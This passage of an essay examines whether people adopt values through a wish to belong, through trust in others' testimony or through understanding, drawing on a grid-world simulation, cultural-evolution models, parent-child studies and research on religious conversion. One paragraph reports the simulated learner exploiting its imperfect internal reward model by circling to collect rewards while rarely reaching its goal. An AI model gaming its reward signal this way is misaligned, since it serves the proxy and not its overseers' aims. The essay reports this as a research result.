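This resembles Kelman's identification, in which a person keeps an attitude when no one is watching, but only while they have the relationship in mind. It is less clear whether pride can last once the imagined audience fades. Byrnes finds evidence on both sides. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed, which suggests that his honesty depends on some chance of discovery. People who spend long periods alone or gain unchecked power do sometimes start behaving badly. On the other hand, he dreads being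 caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't mind, and openly disagreeing with someone who will think less of him for it hardly troubles him if he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in a virtue can last without any realistic threat of exposure, but only in some circumstances.

Most of the evidence for this account is that it explains a lot of ordinary behaviour. Byrnes believes the signal comes from small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control hunger and other drives. He says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the neurons that would register whether someone is a friend or an enemy. The brain-scan studies of conformity don't fill this gap, because they measured other regions and mostly used strangers' opinions.

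Approval might also be rewarding without a dedicated circuit. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, proposes that general learning mechanisms could teach people to find approval rewarding in the right social setting. The paper argues that this would be useful because social feedback can be safer and faster than trial and error. A scolding can teach a child to avoid poisonous mushrooms without the risk of dying from eating one. A farmer whose crop fails a year later can't tell whether to blame the seed, the soil or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can frown at a bad technique on the spot. These benefits depend on the neighbour knowing about farming and meaning well, so approval would be worth learning from partly because it carries information.

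One of Byrnes's readers raised a problem about how norms start. Approval can explain why people are honest where others admire honesty, but it is harder to see how it could lead the first person to punish a liar. Punishing liars wins approval only if onlookers take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and they will do so only if they have already seen people punish what they dislike. If nobody had ever punished what they disliked, nobody would expect approval for it, and the practice would never start.

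Byrnes replied with a story in two stages. In the first, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice gets angry and treats her as an enemy. Her anger has nothing to do with approval. After seeing many such quarrels, everyone learns that people get angry at those who oppose what they care about. In the second stage, Carol, who admires Doris, can use this pattern. If Doris loves honesty and Carol gets angry at a liar, Doris will infer that Carol loves honesty too, and Carol enjoys the thought of that.

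The reader found this plausible, although Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how Alice's brain comes to class Beth as an enemy. Even according to the reply, approval needs other motives to trigger enforcement. This only slightly weakens the belonging view as an account of newcomers, because the student only had to notice what people in the house she joined already praised and frowned on.

### A learner that rewards itself

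Byrnes's account is verbal, so it is hard to check whether imagined approval could sustain a behaviour. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) presents a computer simulation of a similar idea. A learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square. Turning carries no penalty, but each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square. The square has no other benefit, so the goal exists only because the caregiver rewards it.

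The learner acts so as to get as much total utility as it can over time, counting later rewards slightly less. While the caregiver is there, its utility at each moment is

U = Rₑ + Rₛ

where Rₑ is the reward or cost from the environment and Rₛ is the social reward from the caregiver. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves, and Rₛ disappears. An ordinary learner then soon stops going to the green square.

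Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave a second learner an extra part, an internal social reward model. This is a neural network that records the caregiver's rewards and learns to predict, from the situation and the action, what the caregiver would give. When the caregiver is away, the learner receives the prediction as its reward:

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, and Rᵢ is the predicted reward.

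Suppose the green square is three steps straight ahead and the discount for delay is small enough to ignore. With the caregiver watching, the trip is worth 0.4 − 3 × 0.045 = 0.265, so the learner goes. Without the caregiver, the trip is worth −0.135 to the ordinary learner, which does better by staying put. If the second learner's internal model predicts 0.38 for reaching the square, the trip is still worth 0.245, so the second learner goes.

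In the simulations, the second learner kept reaching the square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training with one obstacle, it also improved on grids with five by practising on its internal model's predictions. It did significantly better than a learner that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and not significantly worse than one that still received the caregiver's real rewards. In another version, a boulder blocked a second character's way, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that character succeeded. The learner kept moving boulders out of the way in new layouts after the caregiver had gone.

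With a twelfth of the usual training data, the internal model made mistakes that the learner exploited. The learner learned to go round in loops, and its internal rewards rose while it reached the green square less often. In the example above, if the model wrongly predicted a reward of 0.1 for turning on the spot, three free turns would bring 0.3, more than the 0.245 for the trip. Similarly, a convert who left the house after two weeks might keep some outward detail of the fast but lose what the members cared about.

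Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call this process internalization, but it isn't internalization in Kelman's sense, because the green square doesn't fit any value the learner already had. They have shown that a reward from outside can in principle become a motive that works in private, but not that this happens in people. They assume from the start that the learner cares about social reward, and they wrote the equation so that the learner receives its own predictions as rewards.

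The simulation also helps separate understanding from motive. The internal model has a form of predictive understanding, since it predicts what the caregiver will reward. If we removed the last term of the equation but kept the same network, the learner would predict this just as well but would have no reason to act on it. In this simulation, predicting someone's approval leads to value adoption only if the learner treats the prediction as a reward. The simulation doesn't address appreciative understanding, because a green square has no merit for the learner to appreciate.

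### Person-first and desire-first

Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On what Byrnes calls the person-first route, Bob's best friends or favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. Bob takes up wine, enjoys their real or imagined approval, and becomes proud of his knowledge. This route illustrates the belonging view, and with different friends Bob would have taken up something else. Byrnes himself also describes a route to valuing something that doesn't start with other people.

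On the desire-first route, Bob already loves the taste of wine. When he meets someone who talks about it enthusiastically, his pleasure in the subject carries over to that person, and he starts to admire them. Approval Reward then makes him feel proud to be the sort of person that the people he admires would like. Byrnes thinks a second process may contribute. People tend to feel that others share their excitement, like a boy who begs an adult to watch him win a video game and beams even after the adult says he doesn't care. Bob may feel that his knowledge of wine impresses people because it would impress him. Byrnes is unsure of the details, and he regards the two routes as ends of a spectrum.

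He thinks his own honesty developed in the second way. He has always hated feeling confused and enjoyed working things out, and over time he became proud of being accurate and clear with other people. Approval helped make this enjoyment part of his identity but did not create it.

When someone makes friends and then changes, the desire-first route limits how strongly the case supports the belonging view. Bob's liking for wine helped decide whom he admired, so his new friends can't be the whole reason he values it. The student may also have liked silence and self-denial long before she saw the room advertised, and warmed to her housemates because they shared that taste. Her behaviour that winter would look the same either way. A school friend who remembered her giving up sugar for a month at fifteen, and being pleased with herself, would have some evidence of an earlier taste that her housemates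 didn't have.

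## The view that social ties work by supplying evidence and trust

Even if the student had no earlier taste for self-denial, her housemates could have changed her without her wanting their approval. She has lived with them for months and seen that they keep their word. They seem calmer than most people she knows, and they drove her to hospital when she broke her wrist. So when they tell her that fasting is good for a person, she has some reason to think they may be right. On the trust view, friendship matters because it shows her whose word to take seriously, so making friends is one of the ways she finds out what is worth valuing.

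This is what Deutsch and Gerard called informational influence, extended from the length of a line to a way of life.

### Copying without wanting to be liked

Researchers who study cultural evolution, the spread of ideas and habits through populations, think people have evolved rules of thumb for learning from others. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, analysed one such rule, conformist transmission. People who follow it are more likely to adopt the most common belief, value or habit around them than they would be if they copied someone at random.

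If 60 per cent of a group does something and every newcomer copies one random member, about 60 per cent of the next generation will do it too. Under conformist transmission the share rises, in Henrich and Boyd's illustration to 65 per cent. One simple rule that gives almost this figure is to look at three people and do what at least two of them do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If newcomers keep using the rule, the share reaches about 72 per cent in the next generation and 80 per cent in the one after. Henrich and Boyd think a process like this helps explain why the Amish farmers of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, stay so different from neighbours they deal with all the time. If everyone copied at random, contact between the two groups would gradually erase the differences.

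Following the majority helps only if the majority tends to be right. In Henrich and Boyd's model, people live in one of two kinds of environment, and a different behaviour suits each. People first copy the previous generation and then look for the better behaviour themselves, using imperfect clues. Some migrate, and those whose behaviour suits their surroundings are more likely to survive. Because people who look for the better behaviour find it more often than they would by chance, it tends to become the more common one, and a newcomer who follows the majority is more likely to adopt it.

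The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby had objected that conformists would cling to old habits after the environment changed. Henrich and Boyd therefore ran simulations in which environments varied over time as well as from place to place. Conformist transmission still evolved under a broad range of conditions.

Nobody in this model gains anything by being liked, so a strong tendency to conform could evolve simply because common behaviour carries information. People's readiness to follow a crowd therefore doesn't by itself show that they want to fit in. But the model doesn't include people's motives for conforming. Natural selection might have produced the tendency by making agreement feel good, in which case people would pick up useful information by acting on a need to belong.

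Henrich (2008) discusses conformist transmission alongside prestige-biased transmission, a tendency to learn from people whom others admire. A newcomer to a village may be unable to judge who farms well, but can easily see whom other farmers ask for advice. Byrnes attributes 13-year-olds' habit of copying 17-year-olds to the pleasure of imagining approval from people they look up to. Prestige bias would predict the same habit even without this pleasure, because other teenagers admire the 17-year-old, who also knows more than a 40-year-old about how to get by at school.

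There is good evidence that people copy each other a lot. New products and practices typically spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few people are left to adopt them. *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Henrich, 2001) showed that models in which people judge an innovation only by their own experience don't generally produce this curve. Models with biased copying do, especially when the copying is partly conformist. But the curve only counts adopters, so a farmer who plants a new seed because her neighbours' harvests impressed her looks the same on it as one who plants it to avoid seeming backward.

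### Five friends or one source

Suppose that in the autumn the student gives her housemates' doctrine a 5 per cent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 19. She also thinks that perhaps 80 per cent of thoughtful people who looked into such a doctrine would sincerely endorse it if it were right, and 40 per cent if it were wrong, so a friend's endorsement is twice as likely if the doctrine is right. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, she should double her odds for each endorsement, as long as the friends made up their minds independently.

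With five independent endorsements:

- odds = 1/19 × 2⁵ = 32/19
- probability = 32 / (32 + 19) = 32/51 ≈ 63 per cent

If all five friends simply copied one source, she has only one endorsement to count:

- odds = 1/19 × 2 = 2/19
- probability = 2 / (2 + 19) = 2/21 ≈ 10 per cent

Trust matters as much as the number of people who endorse the doctrine. If five strangers said the same thing, she might think each endorsement only 1.2 times as likely if the doctrine were right as if it were wrong. Even if the endorsements were independent, together they would multiply her odds by only 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and raise the probability to about 12 per cent. That is about a fifth of what it was when she heard the same words as many times from friends.

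The student ignored the doctrine when she read it in a leaflet. Over the winter she made five friends who believed it, and by spring she thought it more likely true than false, though none of them had given her a new argument. An observer could easily attribute this change to a need to belong, because the belonging view predicts the same course of events.

The two views imply different responses if she learns that her five friends all got the doctrine from one teacher. If she has been weighing evidence, her confidence should drop from 63 per cent to about 10, but if she wants to belong, she has no reason to change, because her friends are as warm as before. This test could still mislead, because people who want only the truth may forget to ask where their friends got their opinions and so count one piece of testimony five times.

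A religious household is close to being a single source of evidence. The members have heard the same teachers and talk to one another every day, and anyone who loses faith tends to move out. A newcomer would find everybody in agreement whether or not the doctrine was right, so their agreement should hardly affect what she believes. She would learn more from seeing whether the members are calmer and more honest than other people. If she becomes nearly certain on their word alone, either she has reasoned badly or something other than evidence has persuaded her.

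### Knowing a parent's values and accepting them

By studying families, researchers can measure whether people know a value separately from whether they adopt it. Researchers can ask parents what they value, then ask the children what they think their parents value and what they value themselves. Parents try hard to pass on their values, but the psychologists Ariel Knafo and Shalom Schwartz note in *Accounting for Parent–Child Value Congruence* (2008) that parents have only limited success. Parents and children usually agree closely on religious values and less closely on most others.

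Psychologists had long argued about whether children adopt their parents' values more readily when parents reason with them than when they use their power. Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, proposed that discipline of any kind works in two steps. The child has to perceive the parent's message accurately, and then accepts or rejects it. Children are more likely to accept a message if they think the parent's response was appropriate, if they are motivated to take the parent's side, and if the value feels like their own idea. A girl might think a scolding was fair because she trusts her father's judgement, take his side because she loves him, and feel that the value is her own because she understands its point. The model therefore allows trust, belonging and understanding all to influence whether a child accepts a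 message.

Knafo and Schwartz (2003), in *Parenting and Adolescents' Accuracy in Perceiving Parental Values*, studied the first step, perceiving parents' values accurately, in 547 Israelis aged 16 to 18. This accuracy is a matter of predictive understanding, and they measured it by comparing the values adolescents thought their parents wanted them to hold with the values the parents actually wanted for them. Adolescents were more accurate when their parents agreed with each other and when they saw their parents as warm and responsive. They were less accurate when they saw their parents as in conflict over values, indifferent or autocratic.

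Another of their studies suggests that knowing parents' values and accepting them are linked to different parts of identity formation. In *Identity formation and parent-child value congruence in adolescence* (2004), Knafo and Schwartz sorted 267 adolescents into four groups devised by the psychologist James Marcia, based on whether they had explored different identities and whether they had committed to one. Those who had explored knew their parents' values better, while those who had committed were more accepting of the values they thought their parents held.

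| | Little exploration | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| **No commitment** | "Diffusion": less accurate, less accepting | "Moratorium": more accurate, less accepting |
| **Commitment** | "Foreclosure": less accurate, more accepting | "Achievement": more accurate, more accepting |

Adolescents in moratorium somewhat resemble a scholar who understands a sect's values but doesn't adopt them. Those in foreclosure resemble a newcomer who joins a group before learning what it believes. The four groups did not differ in how closely parents and children agreed, although the achievement group should have had the values closest to their parents' if sharing a value required only knowing and accepting it. The differences in accuracy and acceptance may have been too small to show up in the result, or something besides knowing and accepting a value may also produce agreement.

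Attachment to parents also seems to affect whether children accept their parents' values more than how well they know them. Knafo and Schwartz (2012), in *Relational identification with parents, parenting, and parent-child value similarity among adolescents*, again reported on 547 adolescents. Those who identified more with their parents were more accepting of the values they thought their parents wanted for them. But their own values were closer to their parents' only when they perceived their mothers' values accurately. Affection can make a child want to adopt a parent's values, but a child who has misread those values will adopt different ones.

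Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, used a 1988 American survey of 4,963 pairs of mothers and their mostly grown-up children. Of these children, 46.5 per cent knew their mother's political affiliation and shared it, while 23.3 per cent knew it and rejected it. Another 18.5 per cent were wrong about her affiliation and shared the one they attributed to her, while 11.7 per cent were wrong and rejected the one they attributed to her. Children who were right about their mother's affiliation were therefore only slightly more likely to share it (about 67 per cent) than children who were wrong were to share the one they attributed to her (about 61 per cent).

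Hatemi and Ojeda (2020), in *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization*, then looked for what drives each step in 4,852 parent-child pairs. Politicization helped children recognize their parents' politics but didn't make them more eager to adopt those politics. Closeness to a parent made children want to be like the parent but didn't help them recognize what the parent believed. More educated children were no better at recognizing a parent's party, and they were more likely to reject the party they thought the parent supported.

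This is the most direct evidence that people can know others' values without adopting them, and it counts against the idea that predictive understanding turns into agreement by itself. But all these studies rest on the assumption that children first form a view of their parents and then respond to it. Stattin and Kim (2018), in *Both parents and adolescents project their own values*, found signs of the opposite order in 518 parent-adolescent pairs. Adolescents tended to read their own values into their parents and perceived their parents' real values with low accuracy. Many of the children who agreed with an imagined version of their mother may have assumed that she thought as they did. Projection could also make adolescents in harmonious families look perceptive, because a child who already agrees with a parent can guess the parent's values correctly from their own.

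### Warm parents and credible parents

Closeness could lead children to adopt their parents' values out of a wish to please them or out of trust. Some findings favour trust. In *Why Some Adolescents Are Open To Their Parents' Political Communication*, two groups of adolescents had parents who knew a lot about politics. Both groups' parents talked about it at home and tried to influence their children to much the same extent, but only the adolescents who recognized how much their parents knew were open to that influence. This resembles Kelman's experiment, in which a speaker's credibility produced lasting changes in opinion.

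Hypocrisy is also informative. If a father praises honesty but lies to his customers, his children learn that he doesn't think honesty is worth the sacrifices it requires. In Knafo and Schwartz's 2012 study, adolescents who saw a gap between their parents' words and deeds identified with them less and accepted their values less. Assor and Cohen (2025) found something similar when they asked 105 Israeli adolescents how their parents had reacted to their most serious recent misbehaviour. Adolescents reacted more defiantly to warnings from parents they thought did not live by their own values. This held after the researchers accounted for how much the parents tried to see things from the child's side, so the defiance probably isn't just a reaction to cold parenting.

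Still, trust and affection usually grow together in a family. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* describes how children in insecure relationships come to see a parent as untrustworthy, hostile and unresponsive, and reject what the parent tries to teach. Children in secure relationships see the parent as both trustworthy and accepting. When such a child takes on a parent's values, it is very hard to tell whether the child believed the parent or wanted to stay close.

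### Beliefs and ends

The main objection to the trust view is that evidence changes what people believe but less clearly changes what they want for its own sake. The 63 per cent in the worked example was the chance that a doctrine is right, but a doctrine usually mixes claims about how the world works with claims about what matters. Friends can give the student good evidence that fasting makes people calmer. If she already wants to be calm, she will fast as a new means to that end, as in Kelman's internalization.

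It is much harder to say how her friends' endorsement could support the claim that strangers' poverty matters as much as her own comfort. Their endorsement is evidence for the claim only if there is a fact for them to be right about, as Parfit thought there was. Someone who thinks that nothing matters apart from what people care about would learn from the endorsement only what her friends care about. Even a student who became 63 per cent sure that strangers matter as much as she does might not feel motivated to give away her wages, a difficulty Singer ran into with objective reasons.

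A defender of the trust view could answer that testimony gets people to pay attention. Callard's music student, for example, might keep listening because friends with good taste have told her there is something to hear. This is the best reply available, but it concedes that appreciative understanding would explain why she changed, and trust only why she kept listening.

Copying could also give people new ends without any wish to be liked. Henrich and Boyd apply conformist transmission to values as well as beliefs. A child who picks up her neighbours' disgust at eating dogs comes to share their reaction without inferring anything from their testimony. But this kind of copying doesn't give people evidence to weigh. The common reaction is informative only in the sense that following it helped their ancestors survive, and a reaction can help people survive without being right.

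## Religious conversion: whether friendship comes before belief

Religious converts usually gain new beliefs and new friends at about the same time, and sociologists have tried to work out which come first. If understanding changes values, people should normally see the merit of a doctrine before they look for others who hold it. On both the belonging view and the trust view, they should make the friends first, perhaps while the doctrine still seems odd. Finding that friendship comes first would therefore be evidence against the understanding view, but it wouldn't show whether friends matter because converts want their company or because converts trust what they say.

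### Seven steps

*Becoming a World-Saver*, by the sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965), draws on about a year and a half of fieldwork with a small group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. The paper disguises the group's name, but it was an early American branch of the Unification Church, led by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. A missionary whom the paper calls Miss Lee had brought the doctrine from Korea in 1959. Lofland and Stark counted 21 converts by mid-1963 and had complete information on 15 of them.

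They proposed seven conditions for conversion, each of which narrows the pool of possible converts:

1. The person has felt acute tension for a long time, usually because life has fallen short of what they hoped for.
2. They see their problems in religious terms rather than psychiatric or political ones.
3. They find ordinary churches inadequate and come to think of themselves as religious seekers.
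4. They meet the group at a turning point, such as a move to a new town, a failed exam or the loss of a job.
5. They form an affective bond, an emotional tie to one or more members, or already have one.
6. They have no close ties outside the group, or none that hold them back.
7. They spend time with committed members every day.

Lofland and Stark thought that each of the seven conditions was necessary for conversion and that all seven together were enough. Their model fitted everything they knew about the converts, but they had built it from these same people, so the fit does not test the model. The model is still the most cited in the history of research on conversion, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society.

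People who met the first six conditions became what Lofland and Stark call verbal converts. These four people said they believed, and the core members thought them sincere, but they did nothing for the cause. Total converts acted on their belief. They typically lived together, paid their wages from menial jobs into a common fund and spent their spare time looking for recruits. Neither category quite matches value adoption, because the verbal converts' belief did not guide what they did, and the total converts lived among people who would have noticed if they did less.

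The seventh condition turned verbal converts into total ones. One lukewarm believer, the older sister of a German immigrant who had already joined, kept her own flat while members spent 11 months pressing her to move in with them. Within two months of moving in, she was completely dedicated, and she later went back to Germany as a missionary.

Pressure probably had something to do with it, but Lofland and Stark also say that the doctrine "comes alive" for people who live with believers. Members explained even the smallest everyday events as part of a war between good and evil spirits, with the convert at its centre. Anyone who hears this all day can learn to see her own day the same way, which is close to appreciative understanding. So moving in with believers, the step that most obviously depends on company, may change people partly by showing them how the world looks to someone who holds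 the doctrine.

### Doubters who stayed

Lofland and Stark found that people formed bonds with members while still doubting the doctrine, or even thinking it "way out". Miss Lee had done the same. She was seriously ill when she first met Moon in Korea, and after she recovered she felt spiritually alive among his followers. She moved into his house because she enjoyed his company, but she "could not agree with the message intellectually" and decided it was true only later.

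Lester, a graduate student in linguistics and the most intellectual of the American converts, became strongly attached to Miss Lee. He turned his life over to her but still had trouble for some weeks afterward reconciling the doctrine with his intellect. Elmer, who worked in a plywood factory, recalled that when he met her he didn't fully understand but wanted to "unite with her".

The first American conversions also spread through existing friendships. Miss Lee befriended a housewife called Bertha, and Bertha's friends Minnie Mae and Alice converted after her. Alice's husband, Merwin, was next, followed by Elmer, Merwin's friend and workmate. Lofland and Stark concluded that final conversion was, in a manner of speaking, "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

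This is good evidence that people can join before they are convinced, but it doesn't show that the doctrine was irrelevant. Lester was fond of Miss Lee, but he was also still weighing what she told him. He explained that she "keeps answering more and more questions", and that he was beginning to close the holes he had found in the doctrine.

Before joining, all the converts already believed that spirits intervene in the material world and that everyone is on earth for a purpose. Lofland and Stark considered this a very loose match with the group's beliefs, since most of the converts had not expected the world to change suddenly until they joined. But requiring even a loose match excluded many people. One former soldier alternated between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital because he could never decide which had the right explanation for his troubles.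 Bonds with members were not enough on their own. Lofland and Stark mention romantic attachments that led to conversion and "quite a few that did not".

### Which steps have held up

Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies, including the original one, to see which of the seven conditions held elsewhere. Affective bonds mattered in eight of them. Weak outside ties mattered in six, mostly in groups that the public looked down on and that asked recruits to give up their former roles. Greil and Rudy say intensive interaction with members was important in all ten, but their own summary shows no evidence of this for one, a study of Mormons, and they had to interpret the condition loosely to fit another.

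That other case was a UFO group whose recruits almost never had close ties with members before joining and got little support from them afterwards. The group discouraged members from spending much time with one another. Greil and Rudy counted it as a case of intensive interaction because it demanded that members make the group the centre of everything they did, but that demand shows commitment rather than companionship.

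The UFO group and the Mormons were also the two cases without affective bonds, and Greil and Rudy doubt that either involved conversion. The study of Mormons gave no evidence that anyone's outlook had changed, and the UFO recruits had been "metaphysical seekers" before they met the group's two leaders. Both reasons are independent of friendship. Without such reasons, excluding every case that lacked friendship would make the claim that conversion requires friendship impossible to disprove. But the UFO recruits must have got their metaphysical outlook from somewhere, and a study of how they joined the group can't show whether it came from friends or books.

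Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the model on the Buddhist movement Nichiren Shoshu, using Snow's fieldwork as a participant observer and a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper. In the 330 testimonies that gave enough detail, friends had recruited 58 per cent of the converts, relatives 24 per cent, and strangers, usually on the street, 18 per cent. From what Snow saw, the later conversion of people recruited by strangers depended on their forming a bond with someone in the group.

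The evidence did not support most of the other conditions. Only 22 per cent of the 330 counted as religious seekers. Members did not have to loosen their ties with outsiders, and many got on better with their families and colleagues after they began chanting, because the movement taught them to blame themselves for their misfortunes. It also encouraged them to keep their outside friends, who were all possible recruits. Snow and Phillips concluded that conversion of any kind is very unlikely without emotional bonds and intensive interaction.

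The figure of 82 per cent is not enough to establish that knowing a member makes people more likely to join, because members may have invited more friends than strangers. Suppose they invite 820 friends or relatives and 180 strangers, and one in ten of each group joins. Then 82 of the 100 recruits will have come through somebody they knew, even though knowing a member didn't affect anyone's chance of joining. To find out whether friendship matters, researchers have to compare people who join with people who don't.

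In *Networks and Religion*, Everton reviews work on religious recruitment and describes the role of social ties as close to a law of social science. Stark and William Bainbridge found that people who had first made friends with Mormons were much more likely to join the Mormon church than people who hadn't. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and some of those who made friends with Mormons may already have liked what they knew of Mormon life.

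Everton's main exception is the Hare Krishna movement, which required members to cut all outside ties, so they had no outside friends to recruit. But the case study of the movement in Greil and Rudy's comparison found that affective bonds mattered there too. Evidently, a recruit first approached by a stranger can still befriend members before adopting their beliefs.

### What converts remember

Most of this evidence comes from what converts said afterwards, and conversion changes how people see their past. In Snow and Phillips's sample, 69 per cent of members said they had suffered from spiritual problems, such as a lack of purpose, before they joined, and members mentioned an average of about three personal problems each. But some members said they recognized their problems only after joining, so these figures are weaker support for Lofland and Stark's first condition than they seem. One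 man said, "When I joined I didn't think I was burdened by any problems." Another had thought he was "pretty cool" and realized only after chanting for a while that he had been "a total loser".

The model's account of turning points has the same weakness. It places them before or around the first meeting with the group, but members of Nichiren Shoshu usually described a turning point that came after they had joined. For one nurse, it was a convention in San Diego, where she first felt real faith in the practice.

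The sociologist Max Heirich compared Catholics who had become Pentecostals, a movement known for practices such as speaking in tongues, with a matched sample of people who had not. Greil and Rudy report that many of the Pentecostals described high levels of tension, but did not differ significantly from the comparison group in this. Heirich also found that their earlier religious conditioning did not explain the change. Snow and Phillips cite his study, along with work on other groups, to support their view that intensive interaction is essential to conversion.

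Memory can distort the order in which converts report friendship and belief, but it is hard to say in which direction. Converts who now hold a doctrine have a reason to remember that it persuaded them, since loneliness is a less convincing reason to give in testimony. This would make belief seem to have come earlier than it did. But converts who want to show how much the practice has done for them may exaggerate how sceptical they used to be, which would make belief seem to have come later.

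Greil and Rudy suggest trusting converts' memories of events more than their memories of motives and feelings. They would give more weight to a convert's statement that she met the group soon after moving to San Francisco than to her statement that this was a time of great tension. By that standard, we should generally believe her if she says that a cousin took her to her first meeting. The standard is less helpful for deciding whether friendship came before belief. She can probably say when she got to know the cousin's friends, but she may have come to believe so gradually that there is no date to remember.

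Lester's doubts are therefore better evidence than most testimonies, because he voiced them to an observer after he had committed himself to Miss Lee but before he knew how things would turn out.

*Personality change resulting from a religious conversion experience* tested a group of Catholic charismatics before and after the experience and compared them with active Catholics who had never had one. The charismatics came to endorse charismatic beliefs more strongly. Their intrinsic religious orientation (roughly, how far they lived by their religion for its own sake) also rose, while their extrinsic orientation (how far they used religion for other ends, such as comfort or company) did not change. This is some evidence that converts take on new beliefs and don't just learn to talk about them. But the study didn't track friendships, so it can't show whether friendship or belief came first.

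### People who heard the message and went home

The Unification Church later ran residential workshops, where guests heard lectures on the doctrine and met friendly members. Eileen Barker, the sociologist who wrote *The making of a moonie* (1984), found that of 1,000 people who had attended one of the church's overnight programmes in 1979, about 900 had nothing more to do with the movement. About 80 joined for more than a week, and fewer than 40 were still members two years later.

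Critics of the Church have replied that nearly 4 per cent is a high rate for a single overnight stay. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the popular belief that the Church's methods overpowered people. They also show that brief exposure to either doctrine or friendliness has little effect on most people.

The guests who went home are a useful comparison because they had heard much the same message as those who joined. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied both groups and, according to Greil and Rudy, found that joiners had a stronger need for affiliation and fewer ties outside the movement. We would expect both results if people joined to belong, but not obviously if they joined because they understood the doctrine. However, Greil and Rudy report that Barker found joiners differed in how they thought, as well as in their emotions, from both guests who did not join and people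 with no connection to the Church. The doctrine may have made more sense to some guests than to others.

People who joined in those years could not have been hoping for the general public's approval. *The Unification Church*, an overview of the movement, describes a late-1970s survey that asked just over a thousand Americans for their opinion of 155 well-known names. Only 1 per cent said they admired Moon, and no name drew less admiration. If approval drew people in, it came from the members they had met, and it had to outweigh the disapproval of almost everyone else.

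David Smilde's research on men in poor districts of Caracas adds self-reform as a motive, alongside friendship and agreement with a doctrine. Missio Nexus' *Reason to Believe*, a review of Smilde's book of that name, describes a man called Jorge. He and others like him deliberately became evangelical Protestants to reform their lives, for example by giving up drink or drugs, settling conflicts at home or coping with violence. They resemble Callard's aspirants because they set out to become believers before they believed, although their aim was to solve a problem rather than to appreciate something.

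Another man, Aurelio, needed to overcome his problems just as much, and evangelicalism might have helped him too, but he did not convert. Smilde's explanation is that conversion depends on a person's relationships as well as on need or desire. Everton reports that most of the converts Smilde studied came to evangelicalism through social ties, although other factors sometimes played a role. On this account, Jorge's troubles gave him a reason to seek a new way of life, and the people around him helped determine whether he chose evangelicalism.

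### Joining before agreeing

Political activists can also take part in a movement before they share its moral convictions. The sociologist Ziad Munson collected 82 life histories from American anti-abortion activists. Christianity Today's *The Accidental Activists* (2010), a review of his book, reports that only 13 per cent were "self starters", whose convictions had led them to contact an organization. About half had been ambivalent about abortion, or in favour of abortion rights, before they took part. According to Climate Advocacy Lab, 23 per cent were pro-choice and another 20 per cent were undecided when they went to their first event.

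More than half of the activists probably opposed abortion before their first event, but few of them had sought the movement out, so their conviction was seldom what led them to join. Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization* points out that many people with similar backgrounds fervently believe abortion should be illegal, yet only some of them join. Munson interviewed non-activists as well as activists, so he could see that belief alone did not distinguish the two groups.

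His own explanation is that relationships and the feeling of being part of something bigger helped people settle into their views. In a later comment quoted by Lehigh University, he adds that activism changed the religious beliefs of a significant number of activists, although most observers assume religion motivates the activism.

These findings are among the best evidence for the belonging view, because opposing abortion is a moral commitment and many of the activists did not have it when they started. But new arguments and information at their first events may have convinced them. They were also recalling how they once felt, and may have exaggerated how much they changed because it makes a more striking story. This is less of a problem for the figure for self-starters, which concerns who contacted whom.

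Many studies of religious groups treat everyone who joins as converted, but Munson asked activists what they believed before and after they joined. Greil and Rudy cite research suggesting that people may commit themselves to the Hare Krishna movement long before they understand or accept its teachings. Active members of the UFO group had persistent doubts about what their leaders taught.

Social pressure can keep people going to church even when they don't want to. Everton discusses a survey of Black Americans from 1979 and 1980, in which 40.7 per cent of those in the rural South went to church a few times a month, compared with 20.9 per cent of those outside the South. Sociologists Christopher Ellison and Darren Sherkat, who analysed the survey, suggest that some people in the rural South attended just often enough to keep their standing, because the church was at the centre of community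 life. In their analysis, Southerners who had more contact with their friends also went to church more, though Everton warns that contact with friends is a weak measure of a person's whole social network. If this explanation is right, many of these people were complying, in Kelman's sense, and a researcher who used attendance to measure belief would have overestimated the effect of social ties on belief.

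People may also stay in a group because they would lose too much by leaving. Stark and Bainbridge studied a sect whose members were certain the world was about to end. Of the members who were close relatives of the leaders, 14 per cent left, compared with 25 per cent of those related to the leaders only through other kin, such as in-laws, and about two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group. Family ties clearly kept people in the sect, but they may not have kept them believing, because a member who had lost faith in the prophecy might still have stayed for the sake of a sister.

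### Believing before meeting anyone

Some people do come to believe on their own. In 1981 Lofland and Norman Skonovd described six "motifs" of conversion. In the one they called intellectual, a person reads books, watches broadcasts or goes to lectures, feels little or no social pressure, and believes before taking an active part in any group. Greil and Rudy note that several of the motifs could easily turn up among converts to the same group. Rambo (1989) likewise argues that social and religious influences carry different weight in different cases.

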